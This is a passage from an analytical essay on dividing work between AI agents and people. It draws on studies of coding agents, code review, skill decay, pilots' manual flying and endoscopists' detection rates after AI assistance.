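Designing a job around the remaining steps may be pointless if agents will soon do those too. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how quickly the boundary between agents' work and people's work has moved in software. It divides production into six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. A commit is a recorded bundle of related changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main program, usually after someone has reviewed them.

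The first widely used AI coding tool, which GitHub launched in June 2022, completed code as the developer typed, so it helped only with the first layer. Agents released in early 2025 wrote and edited whole files while the developer watched, and gave some help with commits and pull requests. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works unattended and submits pull requests itself. The tools went from one layer to four in under three years. A company that had redesigned its engineers' jobs around the tools of 2022 would have had to redesign them at least twice more.

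Developers have also handed over much of the work the tools can do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In that time, the share of pull requests the company labelled as created by AI rose from almost none to about 90%.

Neither study shows when the remainder will disappear. Demirer and colleagues place none of the tools they studied in the top two layers, projects and releases. In the other study, He and colleagues tried to measure how much each new model had contributed, but an invented model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing use of the tools.

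As agents take over more steps, people also get less practice at the steps that remain. An engineer who finds the cause of 200 faults a year may find only 20 once agents can handle most of them, and later only two. By then she is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, and her two faults are probably ones the agent couldn't diagnose.

Her employer has a growing incentive to automate those last cases. Aleximas gives the example of a task that would cost 10 million dollars to automate. If the job includes 19 other tasks that only people can do, the firm still needs the worker afterwards. If this is the last such task, the firm can abolish the position and save the whole wage. A reader of the post inferred that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

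A supporter of the leftover principle could reply that once the role is gone, nobody needs the lost skill, so money spent preserving it was wasted. This view is reasonable for the company, though not for the engineer. It also assumes that the company gets safely through the period when people still do the last steps but rarely practise them. An engineer who learned the work before agents arrived may remember enough if that period lasts a year, but if it lasts fifteen years, most of the people doing those steps may never have done them regularly.

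### The ceiling on the time saved

The steps that people keep limit the gain from a split. In the billing repair, the engineer needs 240 minutes alone and 100 minutes after the split. Even if the agent did its three steps instantly and without a mistake, she could finish at most 240/100 = 2.4 repairs in the time that one used to take. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. A better agent cannot raise the limit while it does the same three steps, but a worse agent or a less practised engineer can reduce the actual gain.

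| The engineer's work on each repair | Minutes | Repairs in the time of one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Her three steps, as fast as before | 100 | 2.4 |
| The same, plus 20 minutes to catch up | 120 | 2.0 |
| Finding the cause takes 90 minutes instead of 60 | 130 | 1.8 |
| Both of these delays | 150 | 1.6 |
| The agent finds the cause as well | 40 | 6.0 |

In this example, the two delays reduce her gain, but she still does much better than she would working alone. Someone who opposes the split would have to show larger losses than these, or show that the repairs are worse.

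The last row shows why a company may not want to stop at three steps. Each step that agents take over makes automating the next one more tempting. Finding the cause and writing the change each take the engineer 60 minutes. If the company automates writing the change first, she can do a third more repairs. If finding the cause is the fourth step it automates, she goes from 2.4 repairs to 6, two and a half times as many.

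In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company placed no limits on developers' use of AI coding tools. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their median size also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply submitting smaller pull requests.

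Other changes at the company may account for part of that rise. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is that the gain from AI was 1.46 times. This figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compared adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted the tools gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

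The company also changed the human steps, getting around part of its ceiling by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

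The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Unlike the worker in the O-ring model, developers used the capacity AI gave them to make more and larger changes, and reviewers did not examine each change more closely.

A defender of the split could answer that the code did not visibly get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-created pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the discarded reviews had been catching many serious faults, their loss would probably have shown up in these measures. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain.

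Demirer and colleagues followed the work further, from lines of code to releases, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. For all three generations of tools combined, the estimated gain shrank at each stage from lines of code to releases.

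| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the pattern with a model in which each layer combines the output of the layer below with further effort, such as review and design decisions. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. They estimate it at 0.25. A value near zero means that extra code is almost useless without extra review.

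When the elasticity, σ, is below one, unlimited code raises the next layer's output by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If σ is 0.25 and θ is, say, 0.5, the limit is about 1.26. This is well below the 2.4 in the billing repair because Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later layers fixed in this calculation, whereas the engineer spends all the time she saves on further repairs.

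The number of releases measures finished work imperfectly, because a release may contain more than it used to. To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other programs. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

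Their figures do not cover software that companies write for their own use, such as the billing program. A repair to that program has users as soon as the company releases it, so the engineer's 100 minutes are still a bottleneck, though finding an audience is not.

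## Are the steps left to people harder?

The steps left to the engineer may be harder on average than the steps of the repair as a whole, and each may also become harder once an agent does the rest. Either effect can occur without the other, and showing each one requires different evidence.

### Difficulty in the billing repair

Suppose engineers rate how hard each step of the billing repair is for a person working alone, from 1 (easy) to 5 (very hard). The ratings are invented, like the times.

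| Step | Minutes | Difficulty | Minutes × difficulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reproduce the fault | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Find the cause | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Choose the remedy | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Write the change | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Write and run tests | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Decide on release | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 240 | | 740 |

The average difficulty per minute is 740/240, or about 3.1, for the whole task. In the original split, the engineer finds the cause, chooses the remedy and decides on release, so the average for her minutes is 460/100, or 4.6.

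Now suppose the agent finds the cause, chooses the remedy and writes the change. The engineer reproduces the fault because the agent has no access to customer records, runs the tests because company policy requires a person to run them, and decides whether to release the change. She still works for 100 minutes, but the average difficulty of her steps is 240/100 = 2.4, so her part is easier than the task as a whole.

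The leftover principle could produce either split, depending on what the agent can do. If the agent takes 140 minutes of work with an average difficulty of d, the remaining 100 minutes have an average difficulty of (740 − 140d)/100. The remainder is therefore harder on average than the whole task only when the agent's steps are easier than average for a person. A step that is hard for people can be easy for a machine, so this condition may not hold, although people often assume it will.

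The average can also rise without the engineer doing more hard work. She spent 100 minutes of each repair on steps rated 4 or 5 before the company had an agent, and she still does in the original split. If she makes one repair a day and spends the time she saves on easy work, her hard work stays at 100 minutes a day. It rises from 200 minutes to 480 if she instead fills an eight-hour day with repairs.

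These figures don't account for a step becoming harder. In the second split, the engineer has to approve a repair without having found the cause or chosen the remedy. If this raises the difficulty of the release decision from 4 to 5, her average rises only from 2.4 to 2.6. Her part is then still easier than the original task, but the release decision, which could send a faulty bill to every customer, is harder.

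### Which tasks people take to AI

Some companies do assign work in roughly this way. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 businesses that use its AI model, Claude. One approach the report describes was to move people's jobs toward whatever AI could not yet do. TechRadar took the headline of its article, *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, from this approach. Anthropic did not interview companies that had tried Claude and given it up.

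Whether AI makes jobs harder depends on which tasks it takes over. The German technology magazine t3n (2026) overstated the findings of an Anthropic study when it reported that AI was mainly taking over complex work rather than routine work, and that employees were losing skills as a result.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) matched conversations with Claude from November 2025 to the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The database does not record how much schooling each task requires, so they trained a model to predict it from the task's wording. The model predicted that the average task in the US economy requires 13.2 years of schooling, and the average task people used Claude for requires 14.4.

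They then removed every task that appeared in the Claude data from each occupation and recalculated the average, which fell in most occupations. Travel agents would lose the planning and selling of tours (13.5 years) and keep collecting payments (11.5 years). Technical writers would lose reviewing published material and recommending revisions (16.4 years) and keep drawing sketches (13.6 years). The average rose for real estate managers, because Claude covered tasks such as keeping sales records but not negotiating with architects or meeting with boards.

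Appel and colleagues call a fall in this average "deskilling". The word refers to the schooling a job requires. They did not measure whether any employee had lost an ability.

Removing the tasks was also hypothetical, because a task counted as covered if it appeared in at least 15 conversations, whether Claude did the work or only helped. In 52% of conversations on Claude's website, users were learning, getting feedback or refining something with Claude. The share of conversations in which people delegated the work was about the same at every level of schooling. This suggests that people use Claude more for skilled tasks, but not that they are more likely to hand those tasks over completely.

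Schooling is a poor measure of difficulty, too. Appel and colleagues point out that connecting wires to a circuit breaker gets a low estimate of years of schooling, although it takes an electrician's expertise. The model can also overestimate the schooling a task needs. It assigned 17.7 years to a legal secretary's search for relevant laws and court decisions, although the occupation requires 12, because the task description resembles lawyers' work.

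Even where Claude does a whole task, someone has to deal with the failures. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at about 70% of tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% of those at college level. Among requests that businesses sent through their own software, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks that would take five hours or more. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that AI might therefore make experts, who can understand and judge its work, more valuable.

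Two findings from later editions of the index make it less likely that AI is about to leave professionals with only the simple parts of their jobs. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the average conversation involved a slightly lower-wage task than before. Shinde's article on the June edition, *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year*, reports that in tasks from higher-paid occupations Claude added to people's effort more than it replaced it.

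### Two kinds of clerk

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) has better evidence on what happens after machines actually take over tasks. It compares two occupations that lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept solving problems and making decisions that require specialized training. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept counting, stocking and weighing goods.

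| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounting clerks employed in the US | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed in the US | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In their explanation, employment of accounting clerks fell and their pay rose because fewer people were qualified to do what remained of the job. The opposite happened to inventory clerks because more people could do what remained of theirs. The explanation depends on the assumption that each worker must be able to do all the remaining tasks in the occupation. If employers could split off the difficult accounting problems and give them to someone else, the clerks would not need the extra expertise.

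Autor and Thompson tested the explanation on 303 US occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared. They estimated how much expertise each task required from its vocabulary, counting rare, field-specific words as signs of specialized knowledge. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost their less expert tasks, while the reverse tended to happen in those that lost their more expert tasks.

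The same wave of automation can therefore leave harder work in one job and easier work in another. But pay and employment are indirect evidence of difficulty, and other things affect them. Autor and Thompson concede that employers might need fewer accounting clerks just because each one gets more done. Unlike the computers of that period, agents don't need procedures that a programmer could write down, so they may remove quite different tasks from a job.

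Their paper also gives a good example of an easy step that stays with people. Filing travel expenses takes no special expertise, yet most professionals file their own because only the traveler knows why each expense was necessary. An agent can fill in the form, but it still has to ask the traveler for details such as who was at a dinner.

### Which steps people keep within a task

A task in a government database can be as large as fixing a program, and an agent may do most of it while a person keeps a few steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model listed the important decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.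 On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

This is compatible with the January index, because programming can count as skilled work that people use AI for even though the user still decides what to build. It also fits the original split of the billing repair fairly well, since choosing the remedy is planning and writing the change is execution.

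Planning decisions are not always harder, though. A shop owner can decide in a few seconds to ask for a page that sorts orders by postcode, and the agent may then have to solve a difficult problem to build it. The percentages count decisions but don't measure how hard each one was.

The same sessions give some idea of what people need to know for the steps left to them. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations succeeded 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%, counting only successes backed by firm evidence such as passing tests. Knowledge of the particular task mattered more. Across all sessions, users who seemed to be novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time on the same measure, against 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can apparently direct an agent well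 without knowing much about programming.

The ratings of expertise are open to doubt because they came from the same transcripts as the ratings of success. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than the reverse, which may depend partly on how well the session was going.

#### Research at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how much of its own researchers' work AI agents can do. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news article, reports that among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once in over half of those that agents completed successfully. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* omits the success condition and describes people stepping in on more than half of all tasks of that length.

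Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 40, of which 22 needed human help. Over half of the successes needed a person, but the agents completed only 18 of the 100 tasks alone. These figures don't show how often people tried to help with the 60 failures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with figures up to October, reports the share of tasks that agents completed alone. Between March and October, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The share varied widely by kind of work. The figures below are from OpenAI, two of them as given in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

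| Kind of work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

At OpenAI, then, the steps left to people include a good deal of difficult engineering as well as decisions about what to study. The top row is also encouraging for anyone worried about Bainbridge's operators, because people are bad at watching a process that mostly goes well. If agents can do most of the monitoring, people are left with less of it under the leftover principle here than in the plants she described.

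People at OpenAI still do most of the work of choosing what to research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. In the follow-up, researchers said they were better than agents at picking promising ideas and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them doubted this advantage would last long. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

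OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers keep a harder than average share of the work, but they don't measure difficulty directly. An intervention could be a subtle correction to an experiment or permission to use a server. Researchers may also keep a step because they enjoy it or because the company wants a person to decide. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved, which may explain part of the rise from 13% to 35%.

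#### Steps that agents create

Instructing and checking agents, which the split added to the engineer's job, can take a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees respond by monitoring the agents' work and building tools to keep track of them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

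Supervising an agent may be harder or easier than the work it replaces. Skimming an agent's summary of a routine contract is easy, but deciding which of 40 summaries to check against the original contracts is probably harder than reading any one contract. Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical knowledge and implementation, which suggests they expect the remaining work to demand more judgment. However, Anthropic sells agents and uses them far more than most employers do.

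Much less is known about other professions. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents and found that they concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do most of the tasks in both fields on computers. Someone planning to divide legal work between a lawyer and an agent therefore has little test evidence about which steps the agent can do, and even less about how hard the steps left to the lawyer will be.

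### Taking over in the same session

To find out whether automation makes a step harder, researchers have to compare people doing the same step under different conditions. Human-factors researchers have often done this by studying takeovers, in which participants work with an automated system until it fails or the experimenter turns it off, and then do the task by hand. If participants who had more automation then do worse, automation has made the manual task harder for them.

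In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and her colleagues combined 18 studies of people working with different degrees of automation. They concluded that more automation improves performance while the system works but makes people do worse when it fails and they return to manual control. This supports Bainbridge's stronger claim. The effect appears within the span of a single experiment, before people have had years to forget their skills.

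In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the result applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most of the studies were done in laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning think the findings may well be valid for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but not for running a power plant.

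They listed the four studies whose participants were not students and added an experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators handled complex scenarios in a full simulator. They expressed each result as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (performance got worse as automation increased) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (performance improved as automation increased).

| Participants | Performance while the automation worked | Performance after returning to manual control |
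|---|---:|---:|
| Military personnel outside their specialty | −0.816 | No value |
| Active-duty military personnel | 0 | No value |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No value |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | No value |

The middle column supports their criticism. Experienced people did not consistently do better with more automation, so a designer could not have predicted these results from the student experiments. The plant operators had better awareness of the situation with more automation, contrary to what Bainbridge's account would suggest.

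The right-hand column is much weaker evidence. Only the study of air traffic controllers has a value for manual performance after automation, the result that matters for takeover. The operators' awareness is also relevant, but a person can understand a plant well while the automation works and still struggle to run it by hand. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore give good reasons not to assume that experts suffer the same loss as students, but their table can't show that experts avoid it.

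Even the zero for the controllers may hide a difference. The method treats two conditions as equal unless they differ by a statistically significant amount, so a small study can easily produce a zero. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With three levels of automation, for example, a value of −0.816 can mean that people did equally well at the lower two levels and either slightly or far worse at the highest. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about this ranking method, but they used it to make their results comparable.

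Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, who had defended ranking systems by their level of automation. Kaber accepted that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. He thought researchers should describe the levels in more detail, and designers should keep using them because they were handy and nothing better was available. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and that after 65 years the problem was more likely to be the concept itself than a lack of detail.

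Their best example comes from airlines. Several had taught pilots a fixed sequence of automation levels but later abandoned it, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single order. AI agents present the same problem. Both splits of the billing repair give the agent 140 minutes of work, so they would rank equally on a scale based on the amount of automation. Yet the average difficulty of the engineer's steps is 4.6 in one split and 2.4 in the other, and she loses different information in each. An experiment that varied only the amount of automation would be little help in choosing between them.

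### The engineer's own steps

A takeover experiment resembles the moment when an agent fails to write a change and the engineer has to write it herself. Claude Code sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user are somewhat similar. Anthropic reports that novices reached firmly verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without any code written in 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Recovering from an agent's failure evidently takes knowledge of the task. But difficult tasks are also more likely to go wrong, and nobody knows how these users would have done without an agent from the start.

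Most of the engineer's work doesn't involve taking over from the agent, though. Finding the cause of a fault may become harder from her first day with the agent, because she no longer watches the fault happen. If she had watched, she might have noticed, for instance, that the second charge always appears just after midnight. The agent's log may list the times of both charges without highlighting them.

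A company could test this itself by asking engineers to find the causes of old faults that they have not seen but whose causes the company already knows. The engineers would first reproduce a randomly chosen half of the faults themselves, and for the other half they would get the agent's reproduction and log. The company would compare how long the engineers took and how often they were right in each half.

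Reproducing a fault takes the engineer 30 minutes, so she should go back to doing it only if the test shows a fairly large benefit. Suppose she names the wrong cause in 30 out of 100 repairs when she skips this step and in 10 when she does it herself, and each wrong answer wastes 100 minutes. Doing the step then saves an average of 20 minutes per repair by preventing mistakes. It would also have to shorten her search by at least 10 minutes to make up for the time it takes, unless the mistakes do harm beyond the time they waste.

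A test like this would detect the effect of missing information, but not a loss of skill that builds up over years.

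## Do experienced workers keep skills they seldom use?

An engineer who hands all her coding to an agent in January will probably still write good code in February. How well she would write it three years later depends on how fast the skill fades. Psychologists usually study this by training people to some standard, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice.

### How fast skills fade

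*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from such studies. It expressed each loss in standard deviations of people's scores to make very different tasks comparable. If scores follow a normal curve, a loss of one standard deviation means the average person now does worse than about 84% of people did right after training.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss in standard deviations |
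|---|---:|---:|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

The studies in each row used different tasks and training, which blurs the effect of time and makes people appear to remember more after two months than after two days. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less. Only three come from gaps of more than a year, though these are the most relevant to someone who has given up a step for good.

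Later reviews differ on the size of the loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relation with the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) used far more data, 1,344 results from 457 reports, and found a steady decline. People who stopped using a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months if the test measured accuracy, and after about 13 months if it measured speed. But this review covers only skills with a physical component, so it provides little evidence about reading contracts or finding faults in a program.

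Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, for example. Some earlier researchers had expected the opposite, because people can rehearse a mental task in their heads. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people did this, so an engineer who thinks about code all day may lose less than their figure suggests.

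They also found a loss of 1.00 on tests of accuracy and 0.32 on tests of speed. The 2025 review likewise found that accuracy fades sooner. A manager who only times repairs could therefore miss most of the loss of skill, since an out-of-practice engineer may work nearly as fast as before but make more mistakes.

These rates probably overstate how quickly an experienced professional would decline. About 88% of the results Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories, where people had typically just learned the task. Earlier reviews had concluded that the best protection against forgetting is to keep practising long after learning the task. An engineer who has coded for ten years has had far more of this extra practice than any laboratory study could provide. Arthur and colleagues could barely test whether it helps, because only 30 of their results included information about it.

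### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a better comparison, because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years letting computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each flew with a copilot who carried out instructions but, on the researchers' orders, never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

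In one part of the experiment, the pilots followed a programmed route, first on autopilot and then by hand. When they flew fully by hand, they also had no flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this way, but the group still flew fairly well during the arrival, when the aircraft descends toward the airport.

| Instruction during the arrival | Errors on autopilot | Errors fully by hand |
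|---|---:|---:|
| Follow the course | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Keep the assigned speed | 4 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Keep the assigned altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The differences were not statistically significant, though with so few pilots the study could have missed a moderate one.

In another part, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly with beacons, but none still practised with them. Four failed to set the course for the final approach, and seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

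The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said that something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, five of the 16 didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

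These results fit an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that people who had learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months kept most of their skill at the controls, but became much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

The 2014 experiment alone can't show that the pilots had lost any skill. Casner and colleagues had no scores for these pilots from before they relied on automation, and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. The mental tasks may also have been harder than the manual ones. Still, pilots who once passed tests in beacon navigation, never use it and now make serious errors have probably lost some of the skill.

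Much of an office job resembles the mental part of flying, which the pilots did badly. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". An engineer who repairs a billing program does almost entirely this kind of work. Except perhaps for typing, she has no equivalent of handling the control yoke, a skill that survives years of neglect. She has more time than a pilot and can look things up. But the pilots had charts in front of them with the correct headings and altitudes, and many of their mistakes came from not looking at the chart at the right moment.

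#### Following along

Pilots are supposed to check the computer's work, and doing so carefully gives them some practice at navigating. To see whether this practice mattered, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots had thoughts unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time when the navigation computer was working and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots.

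Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. If this is right, an engineer could keep some of her skill at writing code by carefully reading what the agent writes. But the correlation comes from only 16 people, and it has a simpler explanation. Someone who daydreams on autopilot may also be careless without it, and may have been just as careless twenty years earlier. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to assign some people to follow the automation closely and others not to, then test both groups after a year or more.

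### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist guides a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop cancer later.

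Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. The centres were in a randomized trial, so the system turned itself on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the system arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

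The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They performed 1,443 examinations without AI and 734 with it.

| Period | Examinations | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

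The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The rate fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before (0.062) and after (0.063), but they find so few of these that a real change could easily have gone unnoticed.

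#### Other possible causes

A comparison of two periods can mistake other changes between them for effects of AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have been healthier in ways the records don't show, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors who withdraw the camera faster tend to see less, and the study has no data on withdrawal times.

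The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since more ordinary months usually follow an unusually good three months, whatever happens in between. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. She also expects that some differences between the patients remained after the adjustments.

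At 25.3%, the adenoma detection rate with AI was slightly lower than the same doctors' rate before their centres had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. We can't tell from the three rates whether the doctors had become worse. If they had, the AI made up for about half of the loss. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed, the later rates with and without AI would both be lower than the first, and the AI could still have helped.

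Many trials have compared doctors using AI with the same doctors working without it. Mori, the study's senior author, also argues in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that if using AI made the doctors worse when they worked without it, those trials overestimated how much AI helps.

#### A habit or a lost skill

Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the Polish result, even if AI caused the drop in detection. The doctors did 648 diagnostic examinations without AI in the second period, down from 795 in the first. These counts exclude screening, so their unaided practice may have fallen further, but they were still doing examinations without AI regularly. Research on skill decay suggests that people who had done thousands of colonoscopies should not lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months of slightly reduced practice.

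Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who come to rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may keep waiting when working without it. A doctor might correct this bad habit within a week of being told about it, whereas one who has forgotten how to do the work would need retraining.

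In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result more favourably, as "skill reallocation". Doctors with AI may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the intestine and judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They offer no measurements showing that the Polish doctors shifted their attention to anything useful. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study generates a hypothesis and that the field needs well-designed trials to find out whether the effect is real.

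### Three years without a decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such loss. The researchers followed endoscopists at a single centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had an AI detection system, and the centre distributed patients equally between the rooms. After matching patients with similar characteristics, the researchers analysed 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without.

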